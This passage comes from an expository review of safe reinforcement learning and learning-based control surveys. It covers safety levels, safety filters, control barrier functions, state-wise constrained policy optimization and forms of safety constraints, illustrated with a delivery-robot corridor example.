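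The controller then tightens the constraints by the width of the tube. The robot must stay below 1 metre, so the plan must stay below 0.8 metres. If the motors can move the robot 0.5 metres per step and the feedback rule may need up to 0.1 of that, the plan may use only 0.4. The plan must also end in a *terminal set*, a region where a known, simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Otherwise, a plan could satisfy the constraints at every step and still leave the robot with no safe way to continue. At each step, the robot applies the first planned input plus the feedback correction. Since the plan never passes 0.8 metres and the robot is never more than 0.2 metres from the plan, the robot never reaches the stairs, which is a level III guarantee.

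But a designer who knows little about the floor has to assume a wide tube, which leaves much of the corridor unused. Learning can recover some of that space. If data rule out pushes of more than 0.05 metres, the tube shrinks to 0.1 metres and the plan can go up to 0.9. Robust adaptive predictive control does this for models with a few unknown parameters. It rules out parameter values as observations come in, and it satisfies the hard constraints throughout.

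Other methods learn the unknown part of the model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. The tube then contains the robot's true path with high probability, so these methods reach level II. Brunke and colleagues concede that this guarantee can fail in practice, because Gaussian uncertainty does not stay Gaussian when it passes through a nonlinear model, and the approximations that make the calculation fast enough for a real robot can cause it to violate the probabilistic constraint.

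They tested one such method on a simulated quadrotor whose prior model had 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. A linear predictive controller that relied on this model quickly violated the position constraint. The version with a Gaussian process trained on 800 samples (80 seconds of data) stabilized the quadrotor and kept a margin from the constraint boundary in proportion to its uncertainty.

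### Encouraging safety in reinforcement learning

Methods in the second family usually have no prior model, and sometimes the agent must also learn the constraints. Brunke and colleagues assign this family to level I. It includes safe exploration, risk-averse learning, constrained MDPs and robust reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains against disturbances or in randomly varied simulators. Both of García and Fernández's branches would fit in this family. Brunke and colleagues describe the 2015 taxonomy in a sentence but do not use it, explaining that the field has since become much larger and more diverse. They review the field's main trends instead.

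Many methods for constrained MDPs use the adjustable penalty λ from the corridor example, with one multiplier for each constraint:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + Σⱼ λⱼ ( J꜀ⱼ(π) − dⱼ )

Here J꜀ⱼ(π) is the expected total of constraint j under the policy, and dⱼ is its limit. The algorithm looks for the policy that minimizes L and the multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0 that maximize it. After each batch of runs, it improves the policy for the current multipliers and then changes each λⱼ in proportion to J꜀ⱼ(π) − dⱼ.

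The corridor shows what this means during training. The short route brings 0.02 falls per run against a limit of 0.01, and the robot switches to the wide one only once λ passes 182. Let λ start at zero, let the algorithm update it after every 100 runs by 1,000 times the excess, and assume that the robot estimates everything perfectly. Each update then adds 10 to λ. The robot takes the short route for 19 batches, or 1,900 runs, and falls about 38 times before it first tries the wide route. With no falls on that route, λ drops back to 180 and the robot returns to the short one. It continues to alternate between the two and falls on average in one run out of a hundred, exactly as the limit allows. (A smaller step size would reduce the swings in λ but add to the early falls.)

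Some constrained methods do better than this. Constrained policy optimization, by Achiam and colleagues, restricts each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one and nearly satisfies the constraints. Other methods need a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints. But Brunke and colleagues report that much of the work on constrained MDPs had been confined to rather naive simulated tasks.

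Their own test used a cart that balances a pole while staying within position limits. They trained three versions of proximal policy optimization, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, each for more than nine hours of simulated time. One was the standard algorithm, one penalized coming close to the limits, and one had a *safety layer* that changed risky actions. The two modified versions matched each other in final performance and had substantially fewer violations than the standard one. The safety layer satisfied the constraints better than the penalty did, but it needed careful tuning.

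Brunke and colleagues write that their benchmark allows a fair comparison of how much data the approaches need, but the figures of nine hours and 80 seconds come from different machines and tasks, and the quadrotor's controller started with a model. The gap plausibly reflects the value of prior knowledge, though it does not measure it.

### Certifying a learned controller

The third family leaves the learning algorithm alone and checks its output. The learner proposes an input u_learn, and a *safety filter* replaces it with the closest input that passes a test:

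minimize over u:  ‖u − u_learn‖²

subject to:  the next state stays in Ω_safe for every disturbance considered possible

The set Ω_safe has to be smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraints. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop. If it is moving at that speed half a metre from the stairs, it has broken no constraint, but no input can stop it in time. The filter therefore needs an *invariant set*, a set of states in which some policy can keep the robot forever, despite the assumed disturbances.

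A *control barrier function* B describes such a set by a single number, which is zero or more inside it and negative outside. In the simplest form that Brunke and colleagues give, some available input must always satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −B(x)

so B may fall quickly while the robot is far from the boundary, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once B reaches zero. Take a slow robot that can change its speed at once, and let B be its distance from the stairs in metres. The condition then says that its speed towards the stairs, in metres per second, may not exceed that distance. At 2 metres it may approach at 2 metres per second, and at half a metre at 0.5. If the learned controller asks for 1 metre per second at that point, the filter reduces it to 0.5. For a robot that needs time to brake, the distance alone is not a valid barrier function, because the condition may demand a speed that the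 brakes cannot deliver. Its designers would have to include the braking distance in B.

Disturbances require a further margin. If a sloping floor can carry the robot towards the stairs at 0.1 metres per second, the filter must subtract that amount from the permitted speed, and at the edge the robot must back away. When designers use data to estimate such effects, a learning error can lead the filter to approve an unsafe input. Methods that allow for every error within a known bound can still reach level III, while those that rely on a statistical estimate reach level II.

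A filter can also use a *backup controller* instead of an explicit formula for the safe set. Before the robot carries out a proposed input, the filter predicts every state that could follow. It accepts the input only if all of these states satisfy the constraints and a backup action is available from each. Otherwise it applies the backup action found at the previous step. If its assumptions hold, the filter reaches level III even when the agent does not account for safety.

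Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, turned tube-based predictive control into a safety filter. Their controller still plans ahead under tightened constraints, but it chooses the plan whose first input is closest to the learner's proposal instead of the plan that best meets a performance objective. Brunke and colleagues applied a filter based on this work to a poorly trained cart-pole policy. The filter kept the policy within constraints that it had violated on its own, and intervened most when the cart-pole was close to the constraint boundary. The learner usually doesn't take the filter into account, so it may keep proposing inputs that the filter has to override, which makes the robot perform worse than it could.

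The classification of safety critics shows how strictly Brunke and colleagues apply their principle. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates whether an action will lead to failure, and the agent uses it to reject dangerous actions. It operates much like a filter, and a scheme that classifies methods by how they correct actions might well group the two together. Brunke and colleagues place safety critics in the reinforcement learning family at level I, because the decision to reject an action depends on an estimate that the agent learned without a model.

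### Level against data

One diagram in the review summarizes the scheme by arranging the approaches by safety level and reliance on data. The families that use a prior model are at levels II and III, and reinforcement learning without one is at level I. The diagram shows that a designer who wants to make fewer assumptions about the robot generally has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Level I fairly describes most methods in the reinforcement learning family, but not all of them. SafeOpt and its relatives, which belong to this family, use Gaussian processes to try only inputs that should stay above a safety threshold, and Brunke and colleagues define safety for these methods by the formulas of levels II and III. The family also includes Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which keeps the agent able to return to earlier states with at least a given probability.

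An appendix table also lists, for each group of papers, which part of the model the designers supplied and which part the robot learned. It records whether constraint satisfaction and stability apply during learning or only afterwards, which disturbances the final policy can withstand, and what task the researchers tested. The entries for constraints separate limits on inputs and states from limits on whole trajectories. García and Fernández's comparison had no column for when safety applies.

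The distinction matters even among the certified controllers. The table lists 21 works that use safe sets of the kind described above. All 21 satisfy constraints after learning, but only 15 also do so during learning. Most of the other six are barrier-function methods that learn how an uncertain robot affects the barrier condition, so their filters are least reliable at the start. The table has no column for the safety level, so anyone who wants a method with both a level III guarantee and safety from the start of learning has to look up the level in the text and the timing in the appendix.

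### Guarantees and the assumptions behind them

The argument for classifying methods this way is that, as Brunke and colleagues write, safety guarantees can only derive from "the assumptions and structure captured by the problem formalization". Two methods with the same objective and exploration strategy may therefore have completely different guarantees, and a scheme that does not record their assumptions will not show the difference.

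This seems right, as the tube example shows. If the floor can in fact push the robot by 0.15 metres per step, the gap can reach 0.3, and a robot that follows a plan at 0.8 can end up at 1.1, on the stairs. The algorithm has worked correctly and the proof is still valid, but the assumption about the floor was false. A level III guarantee based on a guessed bound may therefore be less reliable than a level II guarantee based on careful measurement, and the level alone doesn't show this. Brunke and colleagues list verifying such assumptions as an open challenge, since they are difficult to check before the robot operates.

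*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) supports the same point with experiments. It compares several filters on a simulated car on a race track, using the same driving controller for each and 100 trials per experiment. Two hand-derived barrier functions kept the car safe in 68% and 86% of trials, while filters with learned neural networks averaged between 99% and 100%. The hand-derived functions have stronger theory behind them, but that theory did not cover this problem. One function accounted only for the edges of the track, not for the limits on speed and turning. The other combined several constraints with no guarantee that the result was a valid barrier function. Neither filter enforced the limits on the car's inputs.

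The good results do not give the neural networks a guarantee, because a network only approximates a valid safety function. Wang, Cohen and colleagues describe how researchers can add one afterwards. They draw N starting states at random from the set that the network considers safe, simulate the car from each, and count the failures k. If

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, then with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the starting states in the set leads to failure. With no failures at all, 2,292 runs are enough to show that at most 1% of starting states are unsafe, with one chance in ten billion that an unrepresentative sample has misled the researchers. In their second study, on a more realistic racing car, Wang, Cohen and colleagues used a million starting states and simulated two seconds from each.

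This guarantee resembles level II, but the probability is defined differently. In the formula of Brunke and colleagues, it concerns the chance of a violation at each step. Here it concerns the choice of a starting state and covers the whole two seconds, but no time after that. Other researchers verify learned certificates deterministically, for instance by computing a region that contains every state the system could reach, but they need known dynamics or additional conditions on the network. It is therefore hard to assign one level to a whole family of methods, because the same network can have no guarantee, a probabilistic one or a worst-case one, depending on what its designers do after training.

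*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) drops the numbered safety levels. Its co-authors include the 2022 review's senior author and Melanie Zeilinger, who co-wrote the 2020 review. The paper organizes safety around invariant sets: *nominal* invariance when the model is exact, *robust* invariance when it must hold for every allowed disturbance, and *stochastic* invariance when it holds in probability or in expectation. It classifies penalties and expected-cost budgets, the two versions of level I, as relaxed safety formulations.

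The underlying principle has survived and is now easier to use. For each family of methods, a table by Schoellig and colleagues lists the required prior knowledge, the treatment of estimation errors and the resulting guarantee in words. For model-free reinforcement learning, the guarantee is "none intrinsic". A Gaussian process requires a prior mean, a covariance function and a noise model, and its guarantee is probabilistic constraint satisfaction. This is better than a bare level because the designer can see what the guarantee depends on. It also allows methods to be combined. In one of their examples, an agent with no safety guarantee of its own learned to swing up a pole with a barrier-function filter in place. It respected the position limits and reached high returns with fewer interactions than the unfiltered agent.

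### What the robot has to know about itself

The whole scheme depends on the state x. Brunke and colleagues assume that the robot can measure it directly, perhaps with some noise, and leave out the problem of estimating it from sensors. In the tube example, a robot whose position estimate is off by 0.1 metres can be at 1.1 when its controller places it at 1.0, even if the floor behaves exactly as assumed. A robot that relies on a camera can make larger errors, such as mistaking the top stair for part of the floor. No safety level covers these errors unless the designers have included them in the problem.

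The review also leaves out perception, planning and systems with several agents. A second robot in the corridor could count as a disturbance, but a bound wide enough to cover everything it might do could leave the first robot no room to pass. Even for a single robot, the form of the model excludes some common machines. Brunke and colleagues name legged robots, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and systems with time delays. They add that many of the methods had worked only on small problems. For example, computing the largest possible safe set on a grid takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

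Schoellig and colleagues have since extended the problem with a separate equation for what the sensors measure, yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where v is measurement noise. But most of their tutorial still assumes that the controller receives the state itself.

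## State-wise surveys: safety at every step, during or after training

Brunke and colleagues rank limits on averages lowest on their scale and constraints that always hold highest. Zhao and colleagues review only work on limits that apply at every step, and they justify this choice with two examples. A self-driving car must never collide with anything, and a year of careful driving does not make up for one crash. A robot holding a glass must not let go until the glass is on a stable surface, because otherwise the glass breaks and the robot can't undo the mistake.

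In both cases, whether an action is acceptable depends on the current situation. Most early work instead limited a total or a probability, which would let the robot occasionally drop a glass.

### The set of allowed policies

The *state-wise constrained Markov decision process* has the same states, actions, rewards and cost functions Cᵢ as the CMDP. Only the test that a policy has to pass is different:

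CMDP:  Π꜀ = { π : E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ dᵢ for every i }

State-wise:  Π̄꜀ = { π : Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ wᵢ for every i, at every step of every run }

Suppose a fall in the corridor has a cost of 1 and w is 0. Under the CMDP with a limit of 0.01, the robot could choose between the two routes by coin toss, for an average return of 12.82. The state-wise problem rules this out because some runs include a fall. Only the wide route remains, and its return is 11, which is 1.82 lower.

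Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that every policy within the per-step limits also meets a CMDP's limit d if d is large enough, but a policy that meets the CMDP's limit may still exceed a per-step limit. If costs are never negative and d is 0, the two problems allow the same policies in theory. In practice, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that standard model-free algorithms with a limit of zero still violated it after convergence.

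*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests a reason to treat state-wise safety separately. An episode can have thousands of steps, so a total of zero violations is hard to achieve, and the total doesn't show which action was at fault. The case for separate treatment therefore rests partly on what an agent can learn from, as well as on which policies are acceptable.

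The survey also warns against checking only the next step, because a robot can still be within its limits when it is already too late to brake. Most of the methods it covers therefore use an estimate of what will happen later.

### Two divisions and four cells

Zhao and colleagues first divide methods by when the limit must hold. *Safety after convergence* requires only the final policy to be in Π̄꜀, while *safety during training* also requires this of every policy the agent uses while learning. They then divide each group by the agent's structure. A *hierarchical* agent has a learner that proposes actions and a safety monitor that corrects them, while an *end-to-end* agent has a single policy that must learn both the task and the limits.

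| | Hierarchical | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| After convergence | 4 methods, such as Unrolling Safety Layer | 3 methods, such as Lagrangian learning with state-wise multipliers |
| During training | 8 methods, such as the Implicit Safe Set Algorithm | 3 methods, such as an expanding region of attraction |

**Unrolling Safety Layer**, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, needs no model of the dynamics. The agent learns a safety critic Q꜀(s, a), which estimates the total cost that will follow action a in state s. A policy network proposes an action, and if the critic's estimate is above a limit δ, the layer changes the action a little in the direction that lowers the estimate:

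a ← a − (η/Z) · ∂/∂a [ Q꜀(s, a) − δ ]⁺

The ⁺ means that negative values count as zero, and Z rescales the step so that no part of the action changes by more than η. The layer repeats this step until the estimate is within the limit. The published experiments set η to 0.05 and allowed at most 20 steps. Suppose the delivery robot's policy outputs 0.6 of top speed as it approaches the stairs, and the critic's estimate is within the limit at 0.4. Four corrections bring the speed down to 0.4, but if the critic is wrong and the true safe speed is 0.2, the robot is still going too fast.

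A formal guarantee would thus require a perfect critic, which Zhao and colleagues consider hard to prove. They report that the method reached zero violations after convergence on various benchmarks. In later tests by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, a version built on a different learning algorithm did not get close to zero. The two versions train their critics differently, which may explain the gap.

**Lagrangian learning with state-wise multipliers** replaces the single penalty λ with a function λ(s). In the corridor, λ(s) can be almost zero beside the lift and large beside the stairs. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, compute it with a neural network and train this network in alternation with the policy. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which describes a software toolkit for such methods, gives the reason for the change: a limit on the average over whole trajectories inevitably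 lets some unsafe runs through. The problem in the survey's notation is roughly

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0:  J(π) − E[ λ(s) ( V꜀(s) − d ) ]

where V꜀(s) is the expected future cost from state s. "State-wise" has a slightly different meaning here, because the limit applies to an expected total from each state and not to the cost of each step.

The survey's example of this approach is the Safe Set Actor-Critic of Ma, Liu and colleagues. It adds an energy function that rises as danger gets closer, before the robot breaks any limit. For the delivery robot, this function could combine speed with distance, so that moving fast towards an obstacle counts as dangerous from two metres away. The method needs no model of the dynamics, but the designers must choose the energy function in advance, and the survey lists no guarantee for it.

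The **Implicit Safe Set Algorithm** uses a simulator to check whether actions are safe. To define its safety index φ(s), which must stay at zero or below, designers need only the robot's kinematic limits. The monitor is a safety filter of the kind that Brunke and colleagues describe. An action passes if φ(f(s, a)) ≤ 0, where f(s, a) is the next state according to the simulator. To find the passing action closest to the learner's proposal, the algorithm searches in several directions from that proposal and simulates one step for each candidate. Zhao and colleagues call this *black-box* dynamics, since the designers can simulate what an action would do without seeing the equations. With *white-box* dynamics, they also have the equations.

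*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the system reaches the safe set in finite time and then stays there. On Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had no safety violations and earned 95% (± 9%) of the reward of leading safe methods. The paper calls the algorithm model-free, but only in the sense that it needs no equations. It still requires an accurate simulator, and the proof applies to a real robot only to the extent that the simulator predicts the robot's behavior correctly.

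*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the **expanding region of attraction**. The agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region, and its designers supply a Lyapunov function v, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step, a system that starts in the region where v is at most some constant c never leaves it.

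The agent models the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process. In each round, it finds the largest c for which it can be confident that the policy lowers v throughout the region. It then tries the action in that region that the model is least certain about, adds the result to its data and improves the policy. As the model improves, c can grow.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, these experiments never take the system out of the true safe region. In simulation, the agent learned to control an inverted pendulum without ever letting it fall. The proof assumes a known bound on the model's error and a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next. A suitable v is hard to find, and old measurements can become misleading if the dynamics drift.

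### What the guarantees depend on

Zhao and colleagues write that every theoretical guarantee "comes with a price", namely assumptions about the dynamics or access to prior knowledge. Their overview table of 18 methods is consistent with this, as it lists assumptions for all ten methods that have a guarantee. It lists none for six of the other eight. The remaining two, Safety Layer and Safe Set Actor-Critic, make an assumption but have no guarantee.

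This is weak evidence, because every proof has premises, so the ten entries could hardly have been empty. The survey also claims, more interestingly, that weaker assumptions lead to weaker guarantees, but the table can't show whether they do because its guarantee column contains only ticks and crosses.

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) replaces the simulator of the Implicit Safe Set Algorithm with a model learned from recorded data. Its theorem guarantees only with probability 1 − δ that the safety index will be zero or below in the next step. The survey's table gives this method the same tick as one that uses exact equations.

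The assumptions column also shows an error in the survey's text. Zhao and colleagues introduce the end-to-end methods for safety during training as agents without prior knowledge of the environment, but the table lists a safe default policy and a smoothness bound for Berkenkamp and colleagues, and black-box dynamics for the other two.

Guarantees are also much more common among the methods for safety during training, where nine of 11 have one, than among those for safety after convergence, where one of seven does. The two without one in the first group, Safety Layer and Recovery RL, do not meet the survey's definition of that group, which requires every policy during training to be safe. The survey seems to group methods by their purpose as much as by what they achieve.

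Zhao and colleagues draw two trade-offs from the comparison. The first is between guarantees and scalability. Exact equations make a proof fairly straightforward, but only for a limited class of machines. ShieldNN, a safety filter for vehicles, depends on one model of how a vehicle steers. The dynamics of humanoid or snake-like robots are too complicated for this kind of theory.

Learning the dynamics from data is more flexible, but the amount of data needed can limit this approach. Zhao and colleagues note that the probabilistic version of the safe set algorithm needs samples from a grid over the whole state space. With ten values per variable, the grid has 100 points for two variables and a trillion for twelve. Methods that assume little about the dynamics scale more easily but do not guarantee safety.

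The second trade-off is between safety during training and room to explore. An agent that only has to be safe after training can visit unsafe states and learn from them, which may lead it to a better policy, while one that has to be safe from the start must stay in states it can show are safe. A monitor can also make it hard for the learner to improve, because the learner proposes one action and gets the reward for another.

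This second trade-off may be milder than it sounds, since the safe set algorithm kept 95% of the reward. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) also combines the two kinds of safety. A filter corrects unsafe actions during training, and the algorithm also limits the "imaginary" violations that the filter prevented. The learner should therefore come to need the filter less, and it is evaluated without the filter. This agent is hierarchical while it learns and end-to-end afterwards, so no single cell fits it. The survey had explicitly left out agents whose monitor gradually disappears.

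### Later guarantees for end-to-end agents

The survey lists state-wise guarantees for end-to-end agents after convergence as an open problem. It suggests starting from constrained policy optimization, which bounds how much the total cost can rise when the policy changes, and extending the bound to single steps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues did this later in 2023.

Their method limits the highest cost of any step in a run. Existing theory applies to sums, so they track the highest cost so far and add up only its increases. If the costs of four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.7. The agent can then treat the maximum as an ordinary total, and the theory bounds its expected value after each update.

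An expected maximum is still an average over runs. On the corridor's short route, 2% of runs include a fall and have a highest cost of 1, and the rest have a highest cost of 0. The expected maximum is therefore 0.02, the same number that the CMDP would limit. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can still violate the constraints in deployment. They also hold that nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

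The group's next method aims for high probability instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that in a random environment the cost of a step may have no upper bound, in which case no policy satisfies a hard limit. They constrain the mean of the highest cost plus a multiple of its variance:

E[D] + k · Var[D] ≤ w

Here D is the highest cost in a run. In the corridor, a limit of 0.5 on the mean alone would allow a fall in half of all runs. With k = 10, the variance term reduces the allowed share to just under 5%.

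Zhao, Li and colleagues prove that D stays within w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that D has under any policy. Guaranteeing a probability of 99% requires k to be about 10 if ψ is 1, and about 100 if ψ is 0.01. They say they assume no knowledge of the dynamics, but a designer who wants a particular probability has to know ψ, which depends on them.

The experiments covered 19 tasks with seven simulated robots, and in most of the reported results, violations fell close to zero faster than with other methods. These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because the experiments set w to 0, and no policy can meet that limit if costs are never negative and the variance is always positive, as the proof assumes. The implementation also replaces some terms of the bound with tuned constants, and some maxima with averages. The experiments are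 therefore good evidence that the algorithm is useful in practice, but the guarantee applies to an idealized version of it.

Two papers from May 2026 make progress on different parts of the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of state-wise multipliers to oscillate, as the single λ did in the corridor. Using a neural network to set the multipliers makes this worse, because raising the penalty beside the stairs also raises it on safe tiles nearby. Once the robot avoids the stairs, the network gets little data from there and may lose the penalty it learned.

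Their remedy has two parts. A quadratic penalty responds to violations at once, before the multipliers catch up. The network then learns by ordinary regression towards a calculated target,

λ_target(s) = max{ λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 }

where F(s) is zero or less only if the policy stays safe from s onwards, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the process converges to is both safe and optimal. This is the type of guarantee that the survey found missing. It applies to deterministic dynamics, however, and to policy updates that find the exact minimum in every round, which the training of a neural network only approximates.

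Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety during training. Their agent samples several possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets the constraint in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is likely to be close to the true dynamics. As the agent collects data, the models become more similar, and it can be less cautious. In practice, it needed far fewer sampled models than the proof requires, and it also learned safely on robotic hardware.

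Their guarantee covers the expected total cost of each episode, so it is a CMDP guarantee, not a state-wise one. It also requires a known bound on the model's error and a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under every model considered possible. They write that safety during learning is generally "ill-posed" without prior knowledge. The survey's open problem now has a theoretical answer for the final policy, but hard per-step safety throughout training still requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

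### What a limit on each step leaves out

Some harm matters only when it accumulates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues consider limits on totals suitable for energy consumption and overuse of resources, and limits on each step indispensable for avoiding accidents. Suppose the delivery robot's motor is loud, and the people in the offices will tolerate ten minutes of noise a day. A limit on each step would either forbid the noise altogether or allow it all day, unless the state includes a running total.

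A policy can even have a lower cost per step but a higher total cost. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, their method had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several competing methods, because the humanoid took longer, more cautious paths around the hazards. Most people would probably accept that if the cost measured collisions, but they might not if it measured wear on the joints.

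Other harms are acceptable when the benefit is large enough. If a scuff on the corridor wall is as bad as three extra moves, the robot should accept one to save ten moves but not to save two. A penalty of 3 in the reward produces this behaviour, whereas a limit on each step either forbids every scuff or allows them all. Zhao et al. refer readers to the broader surveys by Liu et al., Gu et al. and Brunke et al. for risk-sensitive objectives and limits on expected cost.

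## Sorting by the form of the constraint

A designer has to define the problem before choosing an algorithm, including whether a limit applies to a total or to each step. Wachi and colleagues think a survey should follow the same order and sort problems rather than methods. Their survey covers only what García and Fernández called the constrained criterion, so the agent always maximizes its expected return and only the safety constraint varies.

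### Seven forms

They find seven common forms of constraint. In the table, c is a cost between 0 and 1, U is a set of states the designers consider unsafe, d is the limit, and dₜ is a limit that may vary by step.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ ∈ U} ] ≤ d |
| Joint chance constraint | Pr[ sₜ ∈ U at some step t ] ≤ d |
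| Expected cost per step | E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Almost-sure total cost | Pr[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ] = 1 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | Pr[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ] = 1 for every t |
| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limit | Pr[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ ] = 1 for every t |

A CMDP usually limits the expected total cost. The expression 1{sₜ ∈ U} equals 1 when the robot is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so the second row counts visits to unsafe states. This form suits robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites. The joint chance constraint limits the share of runs in which the robot enters an unsafe state, however long it stays there. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, so the last three forms apply to every run rather than to an average over runs. A varying limit can represent, for example, a speed limit that changes along a road.

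### Two policies compared

Two example policies are run for 100 steps at a time, without discounting. Policy A incurs no cost in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% it incurs a cost of 1 on each of the last 50 steps, like the earlier robot that hit a wall and scraped along it. Policy B incurs a cost of 0.01 at every step of every run, like a robot that always brushes the wall lightly. A state counts as unsafe if its cost is above 0.02.

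| Form | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 0.5, passes | 1, passes |
| Expected visits | 1 | 0.5, passes | 0, passes |
| Joint chance constraint | 1% | 1%, passes | 0%, passes |
| Expected cost per step | 0.02 | at most 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes |
| Almost-sure total cost | 1 | up to 50, fails | 1, passes |
| Almost-sure per step, fixed | 0.02 | up to 1, fails | 0.01, passes |
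| Almost-sure per step, varying | 0.02, then 0.01 for the last ten steps | up to 1, fails | 0.01, passes |

By expected total cost, A looks twice as safe as B, which is a poor ranking if a cost of 1 means an injury. A joint chance constraint with a limit of 0.5% would have ruled out A, so this form can exclude rare disasters if the designer sets the limit low enough. Wachi and colleagues nevertheless group it with the three expectation forms, which they describe as concerned with average safety. They expect the almost-sure forms to be safer and usually to give a lower return.

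### Turning a total into a budget

A limit on a total is awkward to enforce, because no single step shows whether the run will stay within it. The solution is to keep track of the remaining budget η, which starts at the limit and shrinks as the robot incurs costs:

η₀ = d,  ηₜ₊₁ = ( ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ

Without discounting, ηₜ is simply what is left of d. The division by γ allows for the fact that later costs count for less, so the same budget covers more of them. Since costs are never negative, a robot that has overspent can never get back within its budget. The total therefore stays within the limit exactly when every step costs no more than the budget that remains:

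Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d  if and only if  c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ηₜ for every t

Under policy B, the budget starts at 1, falls by 0.01 per step, and reaches zero at the last step. In a bad run of policy A, the first step with a cost uses the whole budget, and the second exceeds it by 1.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought this idea from control theory into reinforcement learning by making η part of the state, so that the agent's actions can depend on how much of the budget is left. They replaced the usual task cost with a large penalty whenever the budget is below zero, then applied an ordinary learning algorithm. The theory requires an infinite penalty, but in practice they used finite ones. On one task, very large values produced more runs with extreme costs, probably for numerical reasons.

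Each trained policy was tested on 100 runs. On a task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms with this addition stayed within the cost limit on every run, while versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it on some. On a double pendulum, methods that limited the average cost learned something close to policy A. They incurred less cost from some starting positions and more from others, and a few runs had about as much cost as those of an agent with no safety constraint.

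When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed η from the state, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. With η included, an agent trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 could work with a budget of 40 or 80 without retraining. On harder robot tasks, a few runs went over the limit, and the method does not address safety during training.

### When one form covers another

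Wachi and colleagues use the remaining budget to argue that some forms of constraint cover others. They compare forms by the sets of policies that their constraints allow, and define three relations:

- *Transformability*: a designer can transform form X into form Y if, for every constraint of form X, some constraint of form Y allows exactly the same policies.
- *Generalizability*: form Y is identical to or more general than a group of forms if a designer can transform each of them into Y.
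- *Conservative approximation*: form Y conservatively approximates form X if, for every constraint of form X, some constraint of form Y allows only policies that the original also allows.

Wachi and colleagues relate these constraints in three theorems. By Theorem 1, a constraint on the expected cost per step is at least as general as one on the expected total or expected visits. By Theorem 2, it also conservatively approximates the joint chance constraint when there is no discounting. By Theorem 3, an almost-sure constraint on the cost per step with a varying limit is at least as general as the other two almost-sure forms. If these theorems hold, researchers can concentrate on the two per-step problems instead of all seven. Wachi and colleagues consider both promising in the long run because they find per-step constraints easier to handle than totals, in theory and in practice.

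Some of the transformations are simple. Expected visits become an expected total if each step in an unsafe state adds 1, and a fixed limit is a special case of a varying limit. Transforming totals into per-step limits needs more care.

**Expected totals.** For any single policy, the budget argument also works on averages. The expected total is within d exactly when the expected cost of each step is at most the expected remaining budget, so Lemma 2 sets the per-step limit to dₜ = E_π[ηₜ]. But this limit depends on π, the policy being tested. At the last of the 100 steps, it is 0.51 for policy A and 0.01 for policy B. Transformability, by definition, requires a single constraint, the same for all policies, that allows exactly the policies the original allows, and the proof of Lemma 2 does not provide one.

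Suppose the corridor has two corners, and at each the robot can either cut the corner at a cost of 1 or go round it at no cost. Under a total limit of 1, the robot may cut either corner but not both. Any fixed per-step constraint that allows the robot to cut either corner alone must also allow it to cut both, for a total cost of 2, because at each corner it then does exactly what one of the allowed policies does there. This argument holds for every cost function and every set of limits, so Theorem 1 is false under the survey's definition.

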